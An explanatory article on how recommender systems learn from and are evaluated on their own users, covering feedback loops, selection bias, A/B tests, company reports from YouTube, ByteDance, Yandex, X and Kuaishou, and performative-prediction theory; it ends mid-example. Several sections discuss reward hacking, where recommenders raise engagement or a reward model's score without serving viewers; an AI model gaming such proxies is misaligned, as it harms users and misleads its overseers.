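# Recommender systems that learn from and are tested on their own users

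## How a recommender learns from the people who use it

A recommender system is software that chooses items for each person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Video apps, music services, online shops and social networks use them. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, place the foundations of the field in the early 1990s. In 1992, Xerox PARC developed Tapestry, a mail filter that used other readers' opinions of a message. In 1994, GroupLens automatically found like-minded readers and recommended news items that those readers had rated highly.

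Those early systems asked people for ratings, but current ones mostly rely on implicit feedback, which is behaviour that engineers read as a sign of preference, such as a click, a purchase, or a video watched to the end. Implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous. Castells and Jannach point out that a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item. Most data sets of this kind also contain no dislikes, only ones for recorded behaviour and blanks for everything else. A blank can mean that the person would have hated the item or that they never came across it.

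A recommender learns from how users respond to what an earlier version of the same system showed them. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a feedback loop with three stages: the service collects data from users, a model learns from the data, and the model's recommendations affect what users do next. The company then judges each new version on those same users, usually by their engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits. Whether this arrangement does any harm is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on how it works.

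### Once round the loop

A video app's catalogue may hold a hundred million videos, and no company can run its best model over all of them while a user waits, so methods that need less computation first pull out a pool of candidates and then narrow it. *RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. For each request, the system retrieves 8,000 videos and cuts them to 3,000, then 500, 120, 10 and finally 6. The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses a smaller pool. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) counted about 1,700 candidate posts per request in the code that X released in 2025, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't follow.

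The ranking model then predicts several responses to each remaining candidate. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which one neural network takes the user's history, the item and the context as input, and a separate output estimates each response, such as the chance of a click or the time the user will spend. X (2026) lists fifteen responses in the public description of its "For You" feed. Most are positive (such as like, reply, repost and follow the author), and four are negative ("not interested", block, mute and report).

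Fifteen forecasts don't make an order, so the system collapses them into one score:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of response $k$ and $w_k$ is a weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw a useful line between the two factors. The probabilities are forecasts, and data can show them to be wrong. The weights are a judgement by the platform about how much each response is worth. In the Twitter code of 2023 a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5; in August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply down to 5.0. Such changes are routine, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

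Those weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actions, so they don't mean that one reply is worth 27 likes. Some responses are much rarer than others. In the Kuaishou data that *UniRec* (2026) uses, the seven responses in the score have base rates between 0.2% and 38.2%. With equal weights, the rarest would barely affect the order, so part of a large weight just makes up for rarity.

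The system sorts the candidates by score, adjusts the list (X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, for instance) and shows the top results. The app logs what the person does. Engineers then retrain the ranking model on the new log every day or hour, or every few minutes at some companies, and the updated model ranks the candidates for the next request.

### Two videos and one free slot

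Suppose the feed has one slot to fill and two videos have reached the ranking model, a lesson on bicycle repair and a clip of two drivers shouting at each other. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Predicted response | Weight | Repair lesson | Shouting clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | +1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Likes | +3 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Hides | −5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Score | | 0.55 | 0.57 |

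The lesson scores 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.55, and the clip scores 0.60 + 0.12 − 0.15 = 0.57, so the clip ranks first. With a weight of −6 on hiding, the two videos would tie at 0.54, and with −8 the lesson would lead by 0.52 to 0.48. The viewer and the forecasts are the same in all three cases, so the ranking changes only because the company judges a "hide" to be worse.

The app plays the clip. The viewer watches to the end, neither likes nor hides it, and closes the app. The log gains one row with the viewer, the clip, the circumstances, and the responses (1 for watched, 0 for liked, 0 for hidden). The next round of training includes that row. Binary cross-entropy, a standard training penalty, equals $-\ln p$ for a response that occurred, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Here the penalty is $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty across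 all responses, so the forecast of a full view will tend to rise a little for this viewer and for similar clips.

The log has no row for the repair lesson. If this viewer is a keen cyclist whose true chance of finishing it was 0.80, an accurate forecast would have given the lesson a score of 1.05, far above the clip's. But the lesson wasn't shown because its forecast was 0.30, so the log contains no evidence that the forecast was too low. Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates, because an overestimated item gets shown and people's lack of interest brings its forecast down, while an underestimated item stays hidden and the error persists. Data from other viewers reduces the problem because the model generalises. If other cyclists finish the lesson, the forecast for this viewer may rise too. But the same model also determines which other viewers are shown the lesson.

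At full scale, a recommender shows users only a tiny share of its items. Li and colleagues followed about 42,000 Kuaishou users for 37 days and recorded 9.4 million requests and 38 million videos that those users actually watched. Users watched about four videos per request rather than six, since they can leave at any moment, or about one in 2,000 of the 8,000 videos retrieved. Nearly 89% of the 82 million different videos in the data set were never shown to anyone in the sample. Users outside the sample may have watched some of them, but the researchers kept only a fraction of the videos that the early stages discarded, so a complete record would contain even more videos without a response.

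### Training data, test data and the live trial

A large model can fit its training examples almost perfectly by memorising them and still do badly on new ones. Researchers therefore hold back some of the data, train on the rest, and measure the error on the held-back examples. That error is a fair guide to performance in use only if those examples played no part in training and come from the same distribution as the cases the model will handle later.

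The second condition is where recommenders get into trouble. Chen and colleagues define the error one would ideally like to know as an average over every pair of user $u$ and item $i$:

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{|U|\,|I|}\sum_{u,\,i} \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(f(u,i),\, r_{ui})\big]$$

Here $f(u,i)$ is the model's prediction, $r_{ui}$ is the user's response to the item, and $\delta$ measures the distance between them. A company can compute this kind of average only over the pairs in its log. The computed error would on average equal the ideal one if the log were a random sample of all pairs, but an earlier model selected the pairs. Splitting the log into training and test sets doesn't help, because the pairs in both sets were selected in the same way.

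If the held-back slice in the example contains a thousand showings of the shouting clip and none of the repair lesson, the test cannot detect an improvement in the forecast for the lesson. A challenger that correctly forecasts 0.80 for the lesson and otherwise agrees with the old model will get exactly the same test error.

An experiment by Marlin and co-workers, described by Chen and colleagues, gives some direct evidence of how far a selected sample can differ from a random one. It asked people to rate randomly chosen items and compared the results with ratings of items that people had picked themselves. The self-picked ratings leaned towards things people liked, and included too many very good and very bad items. Users made the selection here instead of a model, but the statistical problem is the same.

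Offline evaluation, which tests a recommender on logged data, often agrees poorly with live results. Castells and Jannach describe a "weak or missing correlation" between the two. Companies use offline evaluation to draw up a shortlist, then use an A/B test to decide. They randomly assign users to the current version or a new one, run both for some weeks, compare clicks, viewing time, sales or retention, and adopt the version that performs better.

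A live trial fixes much of the problem. The challenger picks its own items, so some users see the repair lesson and the results reflect its real appeal. A model also cannot have memorised responses that had not yet happened, so it is too hasty to call live trials "testing on the training set".

The separation breaks down over successive versions instead. The company logs the participants' responses, trains the next version on them, and then tests that version on the same people. By then, earlier versions have partly shaped these people's viewing histories and possibly their habits. Unless the company has deliberately kept some users apart, it has no one whose behavior shows what people would do without the system's influence. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that only recommended items receive feedback, so adding that feedback to the training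 data amplifies one bias, and adding it to the test set reinforces another. If retraining continues during the trial, each version may also learn from the other version's users, which can bias the comparison.

Testing on fresh data also does not protect against a badly chosen measure. Suppose a company trains a model to increase watch time and also judges the trial by watch time. A version that increases watch time in a way viewers would object to will still win, however cleanly the company separated its two groups.

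### Exploration, proxies and reward hacking

Exploration means showing an item to learn about it, even though another item has a higher score. The app in the example would occasionally play the repair lesson despite its slightly lower expected score, and so gain a row of data that it otherwise lacks. Chen and colleagues list collecting random data as one way to break the loop. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a rule in X's August 2026 code that can lift one post with few views, by an author with few followers, to around fifteenth place in the feed. The blogger read the code with the help of AI, so the post is not the firmest source.

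A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about, such as watch time in place of satisfaction. Proxies can fail without anyone noticing. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. They found that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to get into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them.

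A learning system is trained to increase a number called the reward, and reward hacking is raising that number without achieving what the designers wanted it to represent. If people sit through shouting clips and afterwards wish they hadn't, a model that gets better at finding such clips earns more reward and leaves its viewers worse off, without anyone at the company having intended it. The Stanford result shows a gap between engagement and professed values, but it does not by itself show that training led X's model to exploit that gap.

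### Three claims

Critics of engagement-trained recommenders often make three claims in one breath:

1. The model's own choices contaminate its data.
2. A test scored on engagement cannot reveal harm that engagement does not register.
3. Optimisation favours models that hold attention or change users.

Either of these two claims can be true without the other. A company that trained only on randomly shown items would keep the model's choices out of its data, but its tests could still miss harm. A model trained on badly skewed data might just bore people with poor recommendations, without changing anyone.

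There is little doubt about how a recommender's records become contaminated, but it is unclear how large the effect is and how much of it exploration and statistical correction remove in practice. The claim about tests is close to true by definition, so the dispute is over how much harm the tests miss. If someone who feels worse after an hour of clips comes back less often, a long enough trial would register the harm as lost engagement, but if they come back more often, it would register as a success.

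The claim about optimisation is the hardest to establish, and its two halves need different evidence. Hours of use show whether a system holds attention, but showing that it changes users requires some measure of what they wanted before. Such change is not bad in itself. Castells and Jannach describe recommendation as often a matter of changing what people do by making them aware of better choices, and a listener who discovers jazz through a music app has no reason to complain. The worrying case is a system that scores better because it has made people's attention easier to hold, when it could have served the wants they already had.

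Each kind of evidence bears on only some of these claims. Company papers and released code document how the systems are built, so they bear mainly on contamination. They reveal less about what a system rewards. Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 ranking weights in X's 2025 release default to zero, with the working values stored elsewhere. Mathematical models can prove that contamination, or pressure on users, follows from stated assumptions. Simulations work out such consequences by repeated computation. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) both retrain recommenders repeatedly on the choices of simulated users. Neither models nor simulations can establish that real users behave like the assumed ones. Platform A/B tests measure cause and effect on real people, which the claim about attention requires,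 but a trial scored only on engagement cannot settle what engagement misses. That requires surveys, or outside field experiments that measure mood, attitudes or satisfaction separately. Outside audits can detect that a feed favours some kind of content but, as Bekavac and Mayer object, cannot explain why. Internal documents and court records can show what staff aimed at and what they knew about harm, which bears on the claims about tests and attention, but leakers and lawyers chose which documents became public.

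## What companies report about how their systems are trained

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, was one of the first detailed public accounts of deep learning in a very large recommender. It describes one neural network that picked hundreds of candidates from millions of videos and a second that ranked them by expected watch time. The engineers preferred watch time to clicks because ranking by clicks promoted misleading videos that people soon abandoned. They trained the first network on all views of YouTube videos, including views on other websites, because they reasoned that new videos would have trouble surfacing if the network learned only from views that their own recommendations had produced.

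Minmin Chen and co-workers at Google went further in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). They treated YouTube's recommender as a policy, meaning a rule that maps what the system knows about a user to what it shows, and trained that policy to increase a reward computed from engagement. Older recommenders had chosen the items in the log, so the team weighted each logged response by

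$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy shows item $a$ to a user in situation $s$. If the old system showed the bicycle-repair lesson to one such user in a hundred and the new one would show it to five, each logged response to the lesson counts five times. The correction can't help with an item that the old system never showed, because the log holds no response to reweight.

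### Monolith: from a click to an updated model

Both YouTube papers were mainly about what to learn from the log, while *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) was more about how quickly to learn from it. It described how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, cut the delay between a user's action and a change in the model to minutes. The stated reason was that people's interests can change faster than occasional retraining can keep up with, an example of what statisticians call concept drift.

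When a user taps on a video, the system writes the action to one message queue. A second queue carries the features, the facts about the user, the item and the occasion that the model had when it chose the item. A program called the joiner matches each action to its features by a key unique to each request, which produces a training example. Someone may buy a product days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps recent features in memory and older ones on disk until a matching action arrives.

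Users don't react to most of the items they are shown, so ByteDance discards many of the non-responses before training and corrects for this afterwards. If 1% of showings lead to a click and the company keeps one non-click in ten, the training data contain one click for every 9.9 non-clicks, and a model fitted to them will predict a click rate of about 9.2%. When the model serves users, the system divides the predicted odds by ten, which brings the prediction back to 1%.

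A training worker reads each new example, computes how the model's parameters should change and sends the changes to a training server. The model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy every few minutes. Nearly all of that consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent particular users, items and the like. Only a small share of them change in any one minute, so the system copies just those to the servers that answer users' requests. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, the system has to copy about 400 megabytes. The parameters that all users share change slowly, and ByteDance updates them on those servers once a day.

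To test whether speed helps, they used seven days of public ad-click data from Criteo, an advertising company. They trained a model on the first five days, then replayed the last two in slices. For each slice, the model predicted the clicks before training on it. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing scores 50%.

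| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| About 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| About 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Most of the gain came from updating the model at all. Going from hourly to half-hourly updates added 0.02 points, and the experiment did not test intervals as short as the minute-level schedule that ByteDance uses. In a live test on one of the company's advertising models, continual updating beat batch training by 14% to 18% in AUC on each of seven days. The paper does not explain why the live gain was so much larger.

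The Criteo replay also has no feedback loop, because the ads and clicks were already recorded and the model's forecasts couldn't affect later ones. The live test does have a loop, but AUC only measures how well a model forecasts clicks. A model can get better at that by keeping up with people's interests or by narrowing what they see until their behaviour is easier to forecast, and AUC wouldn't show which had happened.

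### Sona: a music service that updates every ten minutes

The Russian internet company Yandex has described a similar loop in more detail. *Sona Technical Report* (2026), by its Sona Team, presents a single model that can replace more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking stages that follow them in Yandex Music. The team tested the model on My Vibe for smart speakers, a stream that listeners start without naming an artist, genre or mood.

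Sona works rather like a language model, with tracks in place of words. Each track has a label made of three codes, each from a list of 32,000. The model takes in up to 8,192 past events, such as plays, skips and likes, and generates the labels of tracks that might come next. A second part of the same model, the Ranking Module, then ranks these candidates.

The service groups a listener's actions into sessions, with a window of at least 15 minutes. It joins each session to a log of how much history the model had when it made the recommendation, so that training uses the same information. The trainer reads these examples from a queue, and new weights reach the live service every 10 minutes. The delay from a listening event to a production model trained on it is 45 minutes at the median and 60 minutes at the 99th percentile. A separate store records the last 72 hours of the listener's events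 as they happen, so a skip can influence the next recommendations as an input well before it changes the weights.

Yandex's engineers filter out traffic served by probe and evaluation models because it "would otherwise close a feedback loop with the training data". They keep users' responses to the deployed recommender itself.

One of their offline tests measures how selection affects a model. The Ranking Module learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model that grades tracks. The engineers trained one version only on tracks that the production service had played to people. When the module and the teacher each picked ten tracks from a pool generated by the new system, only about three of the module's picks matched the teacher's. When the module had also trained on candidates from the new system, between five and six matched. A log from one recommender is evidently poor training data for ranking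 the items that another would choose. Adding the new candidates is only a partial remedy, because the teacher's grades for them are predictions about tracks the listener may never have heard.

The teacher model learned to grade from a scale that ranks a like above a play, a play above a skip, and a skip above a dislike. Because a speaker keeps playing until someone intervenes, a play may mean only that the listener was busy. The engineers describe listening in this setting as largely passive.

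In the final A/B test, which ran for seven days with 15% of users in each group, Sona raised the number of active users by 4.53% over the existing system, total listening time by 6.30%, likes by 11.42% and spoken requests to repeat a track by 17.99%. These gains are large for a mature product, given that Argus, the strongest earlier model on the same service, raised the number of active users by 1.93% when Yandex introduced it.

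The rise in likes is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it looks, because the company can apparently raise likes by ranking for them, without people listening much more or coming back more. In an earlier test, the engineers ranked tracks with the teacher and varied only the weight on predicted likes. With no weight on likes, the number of likes changed by −1.03%, which was within the noise. A moderate weight raised likes by 6.56%, and double that weight raised them by 11.93%. Listening time hardly changed (+2.05%, +2.45% and +2.28%), and neither did the number of active users.

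Yandex had not put Sona on full traffic when it published these results. The team wants to run a test lasting several months first, and it found that Sona recommended less of the catalogue than the old system did. The team saw no decline in how much new content people explored, and suggests that this may be because Sona trained on the production system's logs. If so, Sona benefited from data generated by the old recommender, and full deployment would end that source of data. The trial would then have measured Sona with help from the system it was being compared against, a bias that arises when groups in a live test share training data.

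### X's published code

Unlike ByteDance and Yandex, which published test results, X has published code. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released the code for its new ranking system on January 20, 2026 through the official xai-org account on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised ten days earlier to release the code and to publish updates every four weeks.

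X says the May 2026 version uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, adapted from the language model Grok-1. It uses the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions to compute the probabilities that go into the weighted sum. The engineers have removed "every single hand-engineered feature", and Sona has none either. Earlier recommendations prompted much of the behaviour in a user's history, so they influence the model both through the responses it trains on and through the histories it uses when ranking. Without hand-made features, the input contains less to offset that influence.

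The transformer scores each candidate post independently of the others. Within one request, it therefore gives a fifth quarrelsome post the same score as if it were the only one, although a later step marks down repeated posts by one author. Li and Gao emphasise that, in the sum, a lot of one response can make up for the absence of another. For example, a post can rank high on predicted likes alone, even if the model predicts no replies.

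X's May release includes a miniature trained model, so outsiders can run retrieval and ranking from end to end. The accompanying description omits the numerical weights, which X published only in August, and gives no retraining schedule or test results. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions whether partial publication makes the algorithm clearer when Grok's role in ranking is unclear.

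Bekavac and Mayer had a similar difficulty with the code that X released in 2025. They found 13 points at which the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release left out, and 36 references to parameters in leftover code from 2023 that the newer system no longer used. Someone who read the files without checking which parts were still in use could easily have described a recommender that no longer existed. They also note that outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code a company runs.

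### How OneRec-V2 turns viewing into reward

Kuaishou has published the fullest account of a recommender that learns by trial and error from its own users. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by the company's OneRec Team, describes a model that recommends each video by generating a sequence of three codes, much as Sona does with tracks.

During training, the previous version, OneRec-V1, proposed videos that were not shown to users. A separate model, called a reward model, estimated how a user would respond to each one, and training made the proposals with high estimates more likely. This took so much computation that Kuaishou could do it for only 1% of users. The engineers also worried about reward hacking, in which a recommender may learn to propose videos that the reward model overrates. For OneRec-V2, they based the reward on what users did with videos the service had shown them.

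Raw watch time would be a poor choice of reward, because a long video can collect more seconds than a short one that the viewer liked better. The engineers therefore compare each play with the same user's earlier plays of videos of similar length. They sort videos into groups by

$$b(d) = \lfloor \log_{\beta}(d + \epsilon) \rfloor$$

where $d$ is the video's duration, $\beta$ sets how wide the groups are and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined for very short videos. With $\beta = 2$, chosen here for illustration, videos of 32 to 64 seconds form one group and videos of 64 to 128 seconds form the next. The score $q$ of a play is then its percentile, the share of the user's past plays in that group that were no longer than this one.

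Take a user whose past plays in the 32-to-64-second group lasted 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 45 seconds, and who now plays a 50-second video for 32 seconds. Eight of the ten earlier plays were no longer than that, so $q = 0.8$. The reward signal follows from a simple rule:

$$A = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } q > \tau \text{ and the user gave no negative feedback} \\ -1 & \text{if the user gave explicit negative feedback, such as a dislike} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

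Here $\tau$ is the cut-off for the top quarter of scores in the batch, the set of plays that the trainer processes together. If the cut-off is 0.75, the play earns +1. If other people's plays in the batch raise the cut-off to 0.85, the same play earns 0, and the engineers leave it out of this stage of training. If the person presses "dislike", the play earns −1 however long they watched. A play earns 0 if the person swipes away after two seconds without pressing anything.

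This rule has no fixed standard for a good video. Roughly a quarter of plays earn +1 each week, whether viewers are delighted or bored. The comparison with the user's own history also shifts. If the user in the example adds ten more plays, all longer than 32 seconds, a 32-second play drops from 0.8 to 0.4. A play length that earned a reward last month may earn nothing now, and the rule always favours plays that are long by the user's current habits.

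Training raises the probability of generating videos assigned +1 and lowers it for those assigned −1. Like YouTube's 2019 correction, the formula uses a ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. But some of the logged videos came from Kuaishou's older multi-stage system, which is too complex to provide a probability for each choice. For those videos, the engineers set the old probability equal to the current model's, so the ratio is 1 and the formula doesn't correct for how the older system selected them.

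The engineers took more care over numerical stability. In the usual formula, the strength of the push against a disliked video grows as $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model would generate it. At $p = 0.01$ the factor is 100, so the formula pushes the model hardest away from videos it was already unlikely to show, and training can collapse. Their method, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization, limits the factor for negative examples to at most $1/(1-p)$, or about 1.01 in this case.

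### What happened in Kuaishou's live tests

By the time of these experiments, OneRec handled 25% of Kuaishou's traffic, enough to test whether a model benefits from on-policy data, meaning users' responses to items the model itself chose. One group's model trained only on responses to the older system's choices. The other group's model trained on about the same number of examples, but these included responses to OneRec's own choices. The table shows changes relative to OneRec-V1 in the main app and in Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app.

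| Measure | Main app, older system's data | Main app, with on-policy data | Lite, older system's data | Lite, with on-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stay time | +0.165% | +0.227% | +0.159% | +0.353% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% | +0.396% | +0.104% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% | −2.231% | +0.575% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% | −0.534% | +4.956% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% | −4.860% | +5.067% |

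With the watch-time reward but no on-policy data, people spent more time on fewer videos and commented about 5% less. With on-policy data, nearly every measure improved, although watch time rose by less. This complicates the claim that on-policy data contaminates training. Responses to a model's own choices can show which of its forecasts were too high, and that benefit seems to have outweighed any harm from the narrower data, at least on Kuaishou's measures.

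The main test of OneRec-V2 covered 5% of traffic for one week. App stay time rose by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in Lite. For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, that is an extra 17 or 27 seconds. Such gains matter to a company with 400 million daily users. If all of them spent an hour a day, an extra 17 seconds each would add up to about 1.9 million hours daily. Seven-day retention, which reflects whether people keep returning, rose by 0.069% in the main app and 0.034% in Lite. Lite gained more in stay time but less in retention, so the two measures do not simply move together.

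OneRec-V2 didn't handle all of the group's requests in that test, so the engineers switched off caching (the reuse of stored results) for a separate 1% of traffic and sent every request to the new model. Comments in the main app rose by 29.2% and likes by 15.0%. But views of "cold-start" videos, new ones with little or no record of responses, fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Lite. A measure the engineers call cluster density rose by 11.7% and 7.9% respectively. They don't define it, but it presumably reflects how similar the recommended videos are to one another. They describe the changes in cold-start views and cluster density as concerning trends and a critical challenge.

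The drop in new videos is the clearest evidence of contamination in any of these company papers. An unwatched new video, like the repair lesson, leaves the next model no responses to learn from. A company that judged the trial by app stay time alone would have approved the change, since stay time rose in both apps. The trial probably understated the damage because it covered only 1% of traffic, and the other 99% still gave new videos an audience and supplied the model with data about them.

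### Does real feedback prevent reward hacking?

The Kuaishou engineers write that rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking, and elsewhere, more cautiously, that they mitigate the risk. Such rewards do prevent one kind of hacking, in which the recommender exploits the gap between a reward model's predictions and people's behaviour. Suppose a reward model overrates clips that open on a crying child. A recommender trained against it will recommend more and more of them, and its reward will rise even if real viewers swipe straight past. If the reward comes from actual plays instead, clips that viewers swipe past earn nothing, because short plays are not rewarded.

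What people do can still differ from what they value. A 50-second clip might promise an answer and withhold it until the end. The user in the earlier example plays 44 seconds of it and feels cheated. Nine of the ten past plays were no longer than 44 seconds, so $q = 0.9$, which will usually be enough for +1. The log is accurate, but the reward does not reflect the viewer's opinion of the clip. Only pressing the dislike button would reverse the reward, and an irritated viewer may just swipe on without pressing it.

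The formula also favours longer videos within each group, even if every viewer watches only what they enjoy. Finishing a 33-second video scores 0.8 and finishing a 60-second one scores 1.0, although both are in the same group. A model could therefore raise its reward by recommending the longer videos in each group, without users enjoying them any more. Narrower groups would shrink the effect. Kuaishou hasn't reported whether its system shifted towards longer videos. The test without on-policy data showed longer watch time and fewer videos, which may reflect such a shift or people watching more of each video.

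Kuaishou also compared the two sources of reward directly, but the comparison can't support the claim about hacking because the groups differed in what was rewarded as well as in where the reward came from. The reward model combined several objectives, while the reward from real users was mostly watch time. App stay time rose slightly more with real feedback, by 0.299% against 0.269% in the main app and 0.213% against 0.163% in Lite. The reward model did much better on everything that takes deliberate effort. Comments in the main app rose by 15.5% with it and by 0.9% with real feedback, and forwards by 12.0% and 0.8%. The engineers attribute this to the different definitions of reward, which seems correct. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* doesn't check whether the reward model's predictions kept rising while actual responses stagnated, which would be a real test for hacking.

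The small lead in stay time is also uncertain. The engineers describe the group with real feedback as having the same set-up as the group with on-policy data in the earlier test, but the results differed. In the earlier test, stay time rose by 0.227% and 0.353%, and comments in the main app rose by 6.4%, compared with 0.9% in the later test. If two runs of one set-up can differ that much, a lead of 0.03 or 0.05 percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference. Kuaishou published no margins of error.

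Watch time is some evidence of satisfaction, because people tend to leave videos that bore them. The rule also removes much of the distortion from video length and gives complaints some weight. The engineers say they have established that short-term watching correlates with long-term satisfaction, but the longest-run outcome in their tests is seven-day retention, which is itself a measure of engagement and barely moved. They concede that they wrote the link between short-term and long-term value into a rule, and that the model doesn't optimise long-term value directly. Watch-time data cannot show how often people watch a video for a long time without being satisfied, or whether training makes this more common.

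### What company papers leave out

Companies choose which experiments to publish, and that choice inflates the gains they report. Suppose a change truly adds 0.2% to the time people spend, and the test estimates it with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If the company publishes only statistically significant gains, its published estimates will all be above about 0.39% and will average about 0.5%, two and a half times the true effect. Nobody outside ByteDance, Yandex or Kuaishou knows how many tests those companies ran but did not publish. Their papers do contain some unwelcome results, such as Sona's reduced use of the catalogue and the fall in views of new videos at Kuaishou. But the companies' own engineers wrote the papers, mostly to show that a new design works.

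The final tests of both Sona and OneRec-V2 lasted a week, which is long enough to see whether people use a service more but too short to see whether they tire of it or their tastes narrow. Novelty can also improve a new recommender's results at first. Yandex acknowledges this problem by planning a test of several months. Outsiders would learn more from that test than from another successful week-long one, if Yandex published the results whatever the outcome.

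A longer test using the same measures would still not show whether users were better off. ByteDance scored Monolith by how well it predicted clicks. Yandex and Kuaishou counted listening, viewing, reactions and return visits. None of the three companies reports asking users whether they were glad of the time they had spent, or measuring their mood, their sleep or what else they might have done with that time.

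## Mathematical models of retraining and of engagement

If their assumptions about users are right, mathematical models can show where a hundred rounds of retraining would lead, which a week-long trial cannot. Researchers use some of these models to study whether a recommender that keeps retraining on data shaped by its own recommendations eventually stabilizes, and the rest to study whether more engagement leaves users better off.

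### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard framework for the data problem. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A recommender's predictions also affect outcomes, because they determine what people see. The resulting change in the data is one kind of auto-induced distribution shift.

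Standard theory assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that appears once someone has deployed a model with parameters $\theta$. With $\ell$ as the penalty for a wrong prediction, they define a stable point and an optimal point:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\quad \theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

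A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate model is evaluated on the data that would result from using that candidate.

Take an app that forecasts how many minutes someone will watch tomorrow and sends more reminders when the forecast is higher. Left alone, the person watches 10 minutes. Each forecast minute adds $\varepsilon$ minutes, so a forecast of $\theta$ leads to $10 + \varepsilon\theta$ minutes of viewing. Engineers retrain by setting the next forecast to whatever happened:

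$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a first forecast of 0, the next forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and the gap to 20 halves each time. When the forecast reaches 20, the person watches exactly 20 minutes, so the model passes every accuracy test, on both held-out data and next week's data, even though the person would watch only 10 minutes without the reminders. The company could measure this difference only by switching the reminders off for some randomly chosen users, and even then it would not know whether users wanted the extra ten minutes.

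This can also happen outside one-number models. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), predictors can shape their data while making forecasts computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no test with realistic computing power can tell them apart.

With $\varepsilon = 1.1$, the forecasts run 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 and grow without limit. Something outside the equation, such as the user's need for sleep, would have to stop actual viewing from doing the same.

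Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the penalty, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the penalty can change. In the proof, two models a distance $d$ apart produce data that differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, and the models retrained on those data differ by at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)\,d$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. For squared error in the minutes example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$.

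If the condition fails, retraining can also swing back and forth. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Drivers who avoid a road because an app forecast a jam there could cause a similar swing.

### Why the most accurate model may push people

In the minutes example, the stable and optimal points are both 20, because the forecast there is perfect. The two points differ once outcomes involve chance. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, an example that is easy to restate in terms of clicks.

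Suppose half of an app's users are inclined to click on a certain kind of video and half are inclined not to. Without the app's influence, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would click. The app forecasts click rates of $0.5 + \theta$ for the first group and $0.5 - \theta$ for the second. Raising a group's forecast makes its users more likely to click, so the true chances are $0.6 + 0.2\,\theta$ and $0.4 - 0.2\,\theta$. The stable point is $\theta = 0.125$, where the app correctly forecasts that 62.5% of the first group will click.

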